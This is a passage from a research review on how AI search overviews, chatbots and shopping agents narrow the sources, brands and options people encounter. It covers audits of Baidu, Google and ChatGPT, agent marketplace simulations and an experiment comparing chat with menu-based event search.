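*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares Google with Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The researchers translated 500 English queries into Chinese and recorded the websites that appeared in each AI overview.

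| Measure | Baidu, Chinese queries | Google, Chinese queries | Google, English queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites per overview | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Share of the most common website | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini index | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

A single Baidu overview shows nearly as many websites as one on Google. The difference appears only across many answers, because Baidu repeatedly uses the same few sites. The most common include an encyclopedia and a question-and-answer service that Baidu owns. Li and colleagues counted these services separately, so the combined share of Baidu's own sites is larger than the 27.1% for the top site. This resembles self-preferencing in shops, but the study did not record Baidu's ordinary search results, which may rely on the same sites.

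The queries also came from English-speaking users, and the researchers sent them from Milan, so people in China might see different results. Li and colleagues used other queries and counted each website only once per overview, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the 0.68 for the four engines.

### Why many sources can become one answer

A search assistant has to merge or drop much of what it finds when it writes an answer, so an answer based on many pages may still present only one conclusion.

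In a hypothetical example, an assistant reads 20 pages about a sore back. Twelve recommend exercise and eight recommend rest, so the effective number of recommendations is 1.96. If the answer recommends exercise and cites four pages that agree, the reader sees only one recommendation, even though the assistant read far more pages than the reader would have. An answer of the same length could have explained the disagreement and included both recommendations.

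Kirsten and colleagues found signs of this with questions that could be answered yes, no or in a mixed way. All ten ordinary results gave the same answer for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems answered yes in 55% of cases, no in 19% and gave a mixed answer in 26%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since each AI answer can have only one label, and a mixed answer may present both sides well.

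How often an answer takes a side also depends on the product. Grossman and colleagues report that 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews took a stance on sensitive topics, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini, which is also a Google product. A written answer can therefore address a question without settling it.

Reading more pages did not make the AI answers more comprehensive. Kirsten and colleagues identified the main concepts that came up for each query and measured what share of them each system mentioned. Ordinary results covered 78% on average, counting only titles and short extracts, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. Ordinary search did better on the queries where the systems agreed least, with median coverage of 67% against 55% for AI Overviews. Many of these queries were vague. For example, "What is an example of inequality?" could be about mathematics or incomes, and a list of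 results can include both.

The answer also changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system and its settings, when the researchers repeated their yes-or-no questions after five minutes. For example, Google's overview changed from no to yes on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. Disagreement that a list of links would show side by side can therefore appear as different answers at different times, and someone who asks only once will not notice it.

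### Fewer visits to other sites

An AI answer is most fairly compared with how people use a list of links, which is usually to open a few near the top. Someone who reads only one page gets a single account, as the reader of an AI answer does. If an overview combines nine pages competently, its reader may learn about more possibilities than someone who read only the first result.

Links beneath an answer widen the reader's options only if the reader clicks them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used either Google or ChatGPT to find the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites but did no worse at the task. The paper also cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people clicked less with Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing search, performed about as well and felt more successful.

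These results are reassuring for tasks with a right answer, but they are weaker evidence about questions on which informed people disagree. For those questions, visiting several sites is valuable because it shows people that the sites differ. An experiment could test this by giving people such a question and asking them afterwards to list the positions they knew of.

Fewer visits may also reduce what there is to find. Publishers that lose readers to overviews earn less and have less reason to let AI systems use their work. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, although the system could still reach their pages. They argue that reputable publishers often block such crawlers, so these publishers lose more visits and the answers rely on weaker sources. An experiment on individual users would not detect such changes in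 the available sources, just as it would not detect the effect of ranked feeds on what people post.

### One-sided questions in conversation

People phrase questions to a chatbot differently from search terms, which could strengthen the narrow search effect. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and write a short essay on it. They randomly assigned participants to use a search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three tools drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

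The main measure was the percentage of a person's queries that fitted their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. For example, a person with three queries that fitted their view and two that went against it would score 60 − 40 = 20 points.

| Average result | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries (points) | 1.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
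| One-sidedness of the essay (points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Extra agreement with an article on one's own side (0.80 = 0.80 points on a 1–5 scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than search engine users, whether or not the chatbot linked to its sources. At about 3.5 queries per person, the 15-point difference amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. The chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than the search engine users' essays, and their stated attitudes did not change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbots still gave fairly balanced information in reply to one-sided questions.

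The last row is harder to interpret. After the task, everyone read one article supporting their own side and one supporting the other, and the chatbot users favoured their own side's article more strongly. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign of polarization. It may reflect an early change that the attitude question was too coarse to detect, but the result comes from about 40 people per group and a single pair of articles.

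The experiment also used a simple search engine that matched words in a small collection, so the baseline was weaker than Google. A second experiment, with 213 people, used a chatbot that expressed opinions. When those opinions matched the user's, the user's questions became even more one-sided.

Leung and Urminsky later tested how slanted questions affect what people believe after reading an AI answer. They showed 774 people a reply that ChatGPT had given to one of two opposite queries. The replies acknowledged the other side, yet readers' beliefs still differed in the direction of the query. The effect was about as large as with Google results for gas prices (0.53 standard deviations with ChatGPT, 0.54 with Google), larger for crime rates (0.53 against 0.29), and much smaller for nuclear energy (0.50 against 1.39). The Google and ChatGPT figures come from separate experiments, so they do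 not establish that either is generally worse.

Unlike a simple search box, an AI assistant can rewrite a slanted question before it searches. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI version of Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do so consistently, and searches about caffeine on the same system still pushed users' beliefs in the direction of their queries. Amani and colleagues also found that assistants take many of their search terms from earlier in the conversation, so a slant in a user's first message could carry over into later searches.

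An assistant's instructions can also affect what users believe. In another of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who read the balanced version had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards (3.98 against 3.40) and rated the answer as equally useful and relevant.

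## AI assistants that recommend products

In about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, users asked for product or service recommendations, according to a measurement cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). An assistant's recommendations can change from one attempt to the next, so researchers in recent audits repeat or reword their requests.

### Estimating how often a brand appears

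Malthouse and colleagues send the same request many times in separate sessions and calculate two figures for each brand. Brand recommendation probability (BRP) is the share of lists that include the brand. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also reflects how high it appears:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*r*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of lists and *r*ⱼ is the brand's position in list *j*. A list without the brand adds zero. A brand that comes first in half the lists and is absent from the others has an MRR of 0.5 and a BRP of 50%. A brand that always comes second has the same MRR but a BRP of 100%.

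When an assistant never recommends a brand in a test, what researchers can conclude depends on how many lists they collected. If the brand is missing from 40 lists, the assistant could still recommend it up to about 7% of the time (with 95% confidence). With 240 lists, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

The team asked six AI models to recommend a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food and a boat cruise. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team sent each request to each model 40 times, which produced 1,200 lists of up to five brands.

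DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of drills. Each list held only five brands, so the 240 lists from the six models could differ only in order. The effective number of drill brands is therefore 5 both in a single list and across all of them. Cat food shows the same pattern, and cruises come close, although Disney Cruise Line appeared occasionally.

Many well-known brands never appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer jackets, and Braun and Philips coffee makers. Popularity bias explains little of this, since market research on how readily consumers think of a brand showed almost no relationship with its MRR outside cruises. The models favoured premium brands over mass-market ones for drills and jackets, which could matter to a shopper on a small budget, but not in the other three categories. The best predictor of MRR was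 how often people searched for the brand on Google, though this is only a correlation. Some of the comparison data were also old. The market shares for drills, for example, came from a 2017 survey.

Some brands reappeared when requests described the buyer and the intended use, such as weekend projects by someone who isn't a professional. Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of 240 lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When requests used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the rates rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could evidently produce both names, but few shoppers would write such a request unless they already knew the brand. Most people who ask for a hiking jacket would therefore not see L.L.Bean among their options.

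These two brands were only illustrations. Malthouse and colleagues say in one place that the needs-based requests were part of a general library, and in another that they were written specifically for the two brands. If they were written for the brands, AI assistants would probably name those brands less often in response to ordinary requests.

### One favourite in most lists

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 207 questions on each of ten topics, 23 for each of nine types of user, such as budget-conscious or health-minded people. In March 2025 they put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. The table shows how often those five included the model's most frequent recommendation for the topic.

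| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 100% |
| Electric cars | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 89% |
| Laptops | Lenovo, 70% | Dell, 85% | Dell, 82% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 43% |
| Weekend getaway cities | Asheville, 31% | Portland, 28% | Paris, 51% |

Averaged over all ten topics, the rates were 71% for Gemini, 76% for GPT and 70% for DeepSeek. These figures show that a model has a favourite, but they are a poor measure of the range of brands it recommends. A brand that appears in every list of five takes up only a fifth of the places. The effective number of brands would be about 31 if 40 other brands shared the remaining places equally, but 5 if the same four brands always filled them, as they did for drills.

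The rankings were very stable when the team ran all the questions five times. For laptops, the correlations between the runs' rankings were above 0.95 for every model. These appear to be rankings of brands over all 207 questions together, so individual answers could vary a good deal between runs while the overall rankings hardly changed.

GPT and Gemini also favoured American options. GPT's ten most frequent weekend destinations were nine US cities and Barcelona, and all ten of Gemini's were in the US. Rienecker and colleagues contrast this with the cities that attract the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia. This baseline is questionable because people rarely cross an ocean for a weekend, and many who ask in English live in the US. It would be better to test whether the suggestions suit the person asking. The researchers worked in Sweden, where Asheville is impractical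 for a weekend trip and Verizon, Gemini's favourite phone company, is not an ordinary consumer option. But the questions did not mention a location, and adding one might have fixed much of the problem.

### What shoppers see on the screen

Malthouse and colleagues used the programming interface (API) for software developers, with web search switched off. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues instead recorded what consumers see. They took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots and sent each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, from the Netherlands and without logging in. This produced 836 answers, 700 of which named a product or brand.

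| Answers that named a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Asked the user a question to narrow the choice | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap between products in repeated answers (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The last row gives the Jaccard similarity, which Grossman and colleagues also applied to Google's source lists. If every answer named five products, two ChatGPT answers to the same question would share about one and a half products, and two AI Overviews would share about three. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the analysis counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

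ChatGPT thus gave the firmest advice, but its product recommendations were the least consistent. The three answers to the same question also differed in whether they called anything the best for 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service.

All three services usually asked what the user needed, but only after naming products. The question can still help someone who replies. The audit stopped after one message, so it does not show how many people reply or how much their replies improve the list.

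The low overlap seems to contradict the finding that six models always named the same five drill brands. This may be partly because the audit mostly counted individual products, so two answers that recommend different DeWalt drills can have no product in common. The consumer services could also search the web, and their answers did not have to fit a list of five brands. A shopper who repeats a question may therefore see new products from familiar brands but still not see the brands that the assistant leaves out.

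API tests are also a poor guide to the sources that consumers see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to the API a fraction of a second after the consumer service answered, the two answers shared an average of 12% of their websites for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. The researchers did not report the same comparison for products. All three audits used sessions without a history, so none shows how a stored user profile would change the list.

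### What people do after a recommendation

In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tested whether recommendations affect buyers by following people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand, the researchers compared the user's behaviour over the next seven days with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks. The main analysis covers only users who had shown no sign of interest in the brand in the week before the conversation.

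| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | After a neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Opened a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

(The first column applies to recommended brands. Brands with a neutral mention had slightly lower rates to begin with.)

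Excluding people who already used a brand mattered. Assistants often mention a product because the user has asked about something they own, such as a Samsung phone. Across all mentions, visits to the brand's site were already 1.68 percentage points above their usual level in the three days before the conversation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the assistant with an increase that began before the conversation.

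Google searches for competing brands that the same answer did not name rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brand, so a general increase in shopping is an unlikely explanation. But this was not an experiment, and no comparison in the study can fully rule out that users were already interested in the recommended brand. For example, someone who has just heard a friend praise a Garmin watch may steer the conversation towards Garmin and then search for it, whatever the assistant says.

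The study also did not observe purchases or report how many people took part. Both authors work at Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how AI recommendations affect consumers.

If the effect is real, recommendations lead some people to consider unfamiliar brands. Visits to competitors that the assistant did not name did not fall, so there is no sign that the recommended brands displaced them, although the study was not designed to test this. A brand's position in the answer did not matter much. Counting all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for brands mentioned first, 2.0 for those mentioned second and 2.5 for later ones. In a short written answer, being named at all may matter more than being at the top, unlike in Expedia's long lists of hotels.

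### Agents that search and buy

An assistant can also compare products for the shopper. Amazon's Buy for Me buys from other companies' sites at the customer's request, and its Shop Direct service covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. This greatly increases what a shopper could buy through Amazon, but how much the shopper benefits depends on how many options the agent examines.

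Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this at Microsoft in a simulated market. One set of AI agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a building contractor, and another represented the businesses. The customer's agent could search, ask businesses about their prices and facilities, and pay for an order. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

gain = value × fit − price

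Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If that average is $20, the value is $40, so a suitable meal for $18 produces a gain of $22. If the restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the same meal produces a loss of $18.

With 100 customers and 300 businesses, agents did worse when each search returned 100 results instead of three. The total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so this did not test its full ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases. The team also tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models.

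Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, some of which then made the first offer. Every model strongly favoured early offers. Agents accepted the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third hardly ever in most tests. It is less clear whether this hurt buyers. If the test used three identical businesses, as a related test of list order did, buyers lost nothing by taking the first offer. But the agents could not have known that without waiting for the other offers, and in a real market the habit would reward sellers for speed over price or quality.

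The scoring penalizes errors heavily, since a single missing feature turns a gain into a loss. The customers, menus and businesses were also synthetic, and companies have since released much more capable models. With a perfect search that returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A shorter list can therefore serve the buyer better if the selection accurately reflects the buyer's needs.

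Newer research still finds that order matters. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 study of shopping agents, agents chose the option listed first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials; 50% would mean that order made no difference overall. The share rose to about 65% when the agents had little else to base a choice on. When two products were identical and cost the same, every model nearly always chose the first. This doesn't harm the buyer, but it determines which of two equally good sellers gets the sale.

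Different agents also choose differently. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) summarizes experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which agents responded to prices, ratings, reviews, list position and platform endorsements, and their responses differed greatly between models. Switching assistants could change a purchase even if both assistants could see the same products.

### When the best product is listed and the buyer chooses another

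The theoretical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* shows that some buyers can end up worse off with an AI assistant than without one, even if the assistant knows exactly what they want, ignores its owner's profits and always includes the best product in its recommendations.

In the model, people comparing two products give full weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in proportion, and less weight to the other. Three companies sell products A (high quality), B (middle) and C (low). Without an AI assistant, the buyer sees only A and C, because the shop doesn't stock B. The assistant can find all three and shows the buyer the two that are truly best for them.

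In an invented example, a buyer values product A at $100, B at $80 and C at $40, but counts quality at half its value when price stands out.

| Pair shown | Product | Price | True gain | Gain as the buyer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | A | $45 | $55 | $50 − $45 = $5 |
| Without AI | C | $16 | $24 | $20 − $16 = $4 |
| With the assistant | A | $44 | $56 | $50 − $44 = $6 |
| With the assistant | B | $32 | $48 | $40 − $32 = $8 |

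Without the assistant, the buyer chooses A and gains $55. With the assistant, A is still available, costs a dollar less and is the best choice. But B is almost as good and much cheaper, so the buyer switches to it and gains only $48. The buyer compares two products either way, so the loss comes from which two products are paired.

Showing A beside C would have led this buyer back to A. An assistant could use that knowledge to help people choose, but a company could just as easily use it to steer them towards whichever products earn the company the most.

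An agent that chooses for the buyer would pick A and avoid the problem at these prices, but sellers would then adjust them. In the model, buyers who underweight quality make it harder for sellers to charge a premium for it. An agent that gives quality its full weight can therefore let the better product's price rise, and some buyers lose in a different way. The overall effect on consumers depends on which products the shop stocks and how much they differ in quality. When the shop stocks A and C and the model has a stable set of prices, the assistant benefits consumers in total, though some still lose.

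This proves that the harm is possible but provides no data on how often it happens. Real assistants also have to guess what people want. An experiment could test the mechanism by always showing the product that best meets a shopper's stated needs and randomly varying the product shown beside it.

### How many options to show

If buyers can explain exactly what they want, one recommendation may be enough. If they say little, a longer list has a better chance of including something suitable. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, a mathematical analysis from May, treats this as a balance between two kinds of effort:

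payoff = fit of the best product on the list − *a* ln *n* − *b* × information given

Here, *n* is the number of products on the list, *a* sets how much effort it takes to look through them, and *b* sets how much effort it takes to explain one's preferences. Suppose a shopper has three preferences, each with two possibilities, such as large or small. An assistant that knows none of them must list eight products to cover every combination. Each answer from the shopper halves that number, so after three answers the assistant needs to list only one.

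The best list length therefore grows exponentially with the number of features that matter. Dong and colleagues express it as *n* = e^(α*d*), where *d* is the number of features and α depends on the costs. For 15 features and what they consider plausible costs, they give α as 0.15 and the best length as 15 products, but the formula yields about nine for those values. The example therefore indicates only roughly that the best list may be longer than the three to five names assistants often give.

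The result also depends on how the assistant chooses products to list. If it samples them according to how likely each is to be the buyer's favourite, the best policy can combine some explanation with several options. If it can deliberately give extra weight to what the buyer said, the best policy in the model relies entirely on either explaining or looking, whichever is easier.

Two of the model's assumptions favour long lists. The first is that the effort of looking rises with the logarithm of *n*, so going from ten products to twenty takes no more extra effort than going from one to two. If each extra product took the same effort to read about, the best list would be much shorter. The second is that buyers always recognize the best product on the list, which buyers in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* can fail to do.

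A fixed list length could also influence what shops stock. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* models a retailer that chooses its catalogue while an AI decides which *K* products each customer sees. The AI fills the list one place at a time, and each remaining product's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight of the products remaining. In a hypothetical example, a shop stocks four products with weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the AI shows two. The product with a weight of 2 appears 54% of the time, but it would always appear if the shop dropped the two products with a weight of 1. A shop that earns most from that product would have a reason to drop the other two, and customers who wanted them could no longer find them there.

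### Advertising in assistants

Companies that sell advertising in assistants generally place it outside the written answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed the official documentation in May. ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to people on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan. OpenAI says it labels the ads clearly, keeps them visually separate and does not let them influence answers. Advertisers pay per view or click and compete in an auction that also takes into account the ad's relevance to the conversation. Microsoft also puts ads below Copilot's answers. It chooses them based on the whole conversation in that session and adds a sentence explaining the connection. Google sells ads in its AI search results. The survey found no official documentation of paid ads inside several other assistants, including the Gemini app, Grok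 and DeepSeek, though that may have changed since.

In August 2026 OpenAI extended advertising to 31 European markets. Ads are most common when people ask for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of such sessions, according to research cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

An ad below an assistant's answer leaves the recommended products in place, whereas ads on Expedia pushed hotels down the page. As in online shops, the ad might even widen the choice, because a brand that never appears in the model's answers could pay to be shown alongside the brands that do.

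The main risk is that commercial interests could affect the answer itself. Users would find this hard to notice because the recommended products already change from one attempt to the next. To test for it, outside researchers would need to repeat the same requests many times in comparable markets with and without ads, preferably starting before the ads arrive. OpenAI could run a stronger test by randomly switching ads off for some users and checking whether advertisers' products appear less often in those users' answers.

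EU and US consumer law already covers deceptive advertising. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid ads or payments for a higher rank, although a court may have to decide how this applies to a recommendation within a written answer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, commission independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of the ads it shows. The Act allows four months to comply, so these duties begin around the end of 2026.

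Ad labels do not reveal other kinds of commercial influence. OpenAI and Google have paid for access to Reddit material, and OpenAI has a similar agreement with the publisher Axel Springer, so business deals affect which sources an assistant can draw on. Retailers are also rewriting their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. If Iannelli and Ai are right that a mention leads people to look up a brand, sellers have good reason to continue, and shoppers could not tell from an answer whether the rewriting had influenced it.

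## Chat compared with menus and filters: a ticket-buying experiment

Audits of AI assistants show which products the assistants name, but not whether people end up with something better than they would with an ordinary search page. Allu and Kagan (2026) tested this in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* by asking 362 adults from New York and New Jersey to search several thousand concerts, shows and games in New York City and pick the one they found most appealing.

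The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three search pages. The filter page (104 people) had menus for the date and type of event, and a search box that matched the exact text a person typed. The chat page (156 people) had only a chatbot and the list of events it found. The third page (102 people) had both the filters and the chatbot.

After choosing an event, participants went down a list of cash amounts from $0 to $50 and chose either the money or the ticket at each one. One in 20 participants then received what they had chosen in a randomly selected row, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The amount at which someone switched to cash shows how much the event was worth to them.

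### One catalogue for all three pages

All the events came from Ticketmaster. The catalogue had 4,066 events for the first round in March 2026 and 3,836 for the second in April, and the chatbot could show only these. When someone sent a message, one language model turned it into a short search query. Software then found the events closest to the query by comparing vectors, as many feeds do with posts. A second model picked the relevant events and wrote a reply of one or two sentences. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

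The system kept no user profiles, so the experiment can show whether a search page narrows what people see without any personalization.

To check that the filter and chat pages could find the same events, Allu and Kagan ran 1,000 simulated requests on each catalogue. Each request gave the type and date of a randomly chosen event and a word or two from its title. The filters always found the event, and the chatbot found it 97% of the time in the first catalogue and 98.5% in the second. This is good evidence that the pages could find the same events when requests were specific, but the check did not cover vague requests. The pages also ordered their results differently, with the filter page listing events by date and the chat page putting the closest matches first.

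### What people searched for and chose

| Average result | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of event searched (out of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Requests for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Search time (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen event (1–7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

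In the first four rows, chat did significantly worse than each of the other pages, though the difference in time between chat and the combined page was no longer significant after adjustment for age, income and other traits. People also rated the search itself lowest with chat.

The results for value are less clear. People valued their events significantly less with chat than with the combined page, but the difference between chat and filters was not significant. After adjustment, the estimated value was $4.20 lower with chat than with filters, with a 95% interval from a loss of about $11 to a gain of about $3. The experiment therefore does not establish that chat led people to less valuable events than filters did, on average, but it does not rule out a substantial loss.

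The filter page and the combined page did not differ significantly in time, satisfaction or value, which may be partly because 51% of the people with the combined page used only the filters. The result suggests that adding a chatbot does little harm when people can ignore it, but it is weaker evidence about how well chat and filters work together.

### People with no event in mind

The largest losses were among the 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. They valued their choice $15.89 less with chat than with filters and $21.14 less than with the combined page, both significant differences. Value did not differ significantly between interfaces for people who had a specific event in mind (18%) or were somewhere in between (47%).

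These dollar figures come from a statistical model that allows for values above $50, the highest cash amount on the list. Across all participants, a gap of $7.72 in the model corresponded to $4.44 on the list's scale. If the same ratio holds here, the two losses would be roughly $9 and $12, still a lot for events worth $25 to $30 on average.

But the researchers asked about intentions only after the search, so the page may have influenced the answers. Someone who had to think of words to type into a chat box might remember starting with a clearer idea.

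Among people looking for a specific event, those who used chat valued the event just as much as those who used filters, but they were less satisfied. They rated both the event and the search about one point lower out of seven, and both differences were significant. Allu and Kagan's conclusion that these people did just as well with chat therefore holds only for the value they placed on the event.

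Newer models made no significant difference. The researchers randomly assigned chat users GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but the assigned model had a limited role. It selected from events the software had already fetched and wrote a short reply, under instructions not to name any events in it. A separate model, the same for everyone, determined what to search for. If a request was as vague as "something cool", that model was instructed to ask a question before showing any events. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a newer assistant could do if it ran the whole conversation and could describe the events.

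### How an empty box narrows a search

Allu and Kagan explain the results partly by what people could see before they typed anything. A menu that lists music, sports, and arts and theatre shows roughly what exists. With an empty chat box, people have to guess what might be there, and the results reflect their guesses. One chat user asked for "food related events", which the catalogue did not have. About half of chat users made at least one such request, compared with 29% of people with filters and 19% of people with both.

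Someone with a menu may notice that a category is missing and never type a request for it, so the counts for the other two pages are probably too low. The researchers' matching method also made some mistakes. In one of their examples, it counted "radio city" as missing from the catalogue, although they list Radio City Music Hall among its venues.

Chat users had also read in their instructions that the events included "concerts, theater, sports, and more", so they knew of all three types from the start. The words "and more" may have encouraged them to ask for things that weren't there. A menu may help mainly by keeping the alternatives in view and making it easy to switch between them, since opening another category takes one click instead of a new message.

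The number of event types people searched also overstates the difference in what they saw. Both groups used the same catalogue, and chat users saw events from an average of 2.10 types, compared with 2.47 for people with filters. The gap was wider for subgenres, such as jazz or musicals. Chat users saw 25 events from 7.7 subgenres, while people with filters saw 36 events from 14.5.

### Taking an early suggestion

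The other explanation, which Allu and Kagan call prompting fatigue, is that chatting takes effort, so people have less patience left for examining the results and compare fewer options. Chat users spent an average of about 73 seconds writing messages and waiting for replies, compared with about four seconds of typing for people with filters. Chat users were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events in the list (63% against 49%).

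The evidence for fatigue is mixed. Chat users spent 141 seconds looking at results and filter users spent 161, not a significant difference. Chat users also had a better reason to stop early, because their list began with the closest matches, while the filter list began with the earliest dates. But when a request is broad, how closely an event matches it is a poor guide to what the person would like. If someone asks for a concert in May, hundreds of events may match about equally well, and the first ten are unlikely to include the one that person would enjoy most.

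Participants were randomly assigned to a page, so the experiment shows that chat caused people to search fewer types of event, make more requests for missing things and choose more often from the top of the list. It does not show that these habits made them value their events less. Across all participants, the value was $2.10 higher for each extra type of event searched, $1.30 lower for each request for something missing, and $4.20 higher when the chosen event was beyond the first ten. These are correlations, and people who are keener to go out may both search more widely and value a ticket more.

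These calculations also combined all three groups without adjusting for the page each person used. Chat users searched more narrowly, so if chat made people value their choices less for a reason unrelated to search, narrow searching would still appear to have that effect. A direct test would add a visible list of event types to the chat page for a random half of its users, then compare what the two halves searched for and how much they valued their choices.

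### An assistant that opens the conversation

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tried a different remedy, an assistant that starts the interaction. Both authors list addresses at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social platform whose posts they used. Their 28 participants browsed feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three of 14 categories, such as food and fashion.

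All 28 participants first used a plain feed and a feed with a search bar, in varying order, for 15 minutes each. Then 14 of them got a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited. The other 14 got an assistant that described their feed (for example, as 75% food and fashion) and offered a few options to click. It asked at most one follow-up question and gradually mixed new posts into the feed.

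| Average result | Feed | Search | User-led chat | Assistant opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories browsed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Increase in entropy (bits) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.24 |

An increase of 1.24 bits multiplies the effective number of categories by about 2.4, compared with 1.3 for user-led chat. As in the ticket experiment, chat that waited for the user did not lead to broader exploration than a more conventional tool. Seven people, half of those with user-led chat, had not opened the panel after five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and the other three hadn't noticed the icon. When the assistant opened the conversation, most people clicked options without typing anything. One compared the options to "a menu at a restaurant you've never been to".

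The study cannot show how much of the difference came from who started the conversation. The assistant also supplied the options and put new posts into the feed, so people would have come across some of the extra categories just by scrolling. The comparisons with the feed and search are even weaker because everyone used those first. The groups were small, each person used the assistant only once, and nobody had to choose anything as consequential as a ticket. People did not feel less in control when the assistant started the conversation, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

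### Suggestions over a longer period

Much stronger evidence that suggestions can help people search comes from an ordinary search box. *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a 2021 experiment on 505,485 customers of a large Chinese shopping platform, which employed one of the authors. When customers in the treated group searched for something general, such as "dress", they saw pictures and words for narrower searches, such as "halterneck". The suggestions were the same for everyone.

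On the first day, treated customers made almost six times as many of these narrower searches as the control group. Only 15.9% of the products that appeared in them had also appeared in the results for the general search, so the suggestions made different products easier to find. The suggestions did not significantly change how much people bought that day.

Over 24 weeks, however, orders rose by 1.6% and spending by 3.2%, especially for products that were not top sellers. Customers also began to use more specific search terms on their own. A more specific search can widen the options a person actually sees if it brings up suitable products that a general search would have buried. Because these changes took time to appear, the ticket experiment, in which people used the chatbot for a few minutes, may not show the effects of regular use. Regular users might learn what a catalogue contains and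 how to ask for it.

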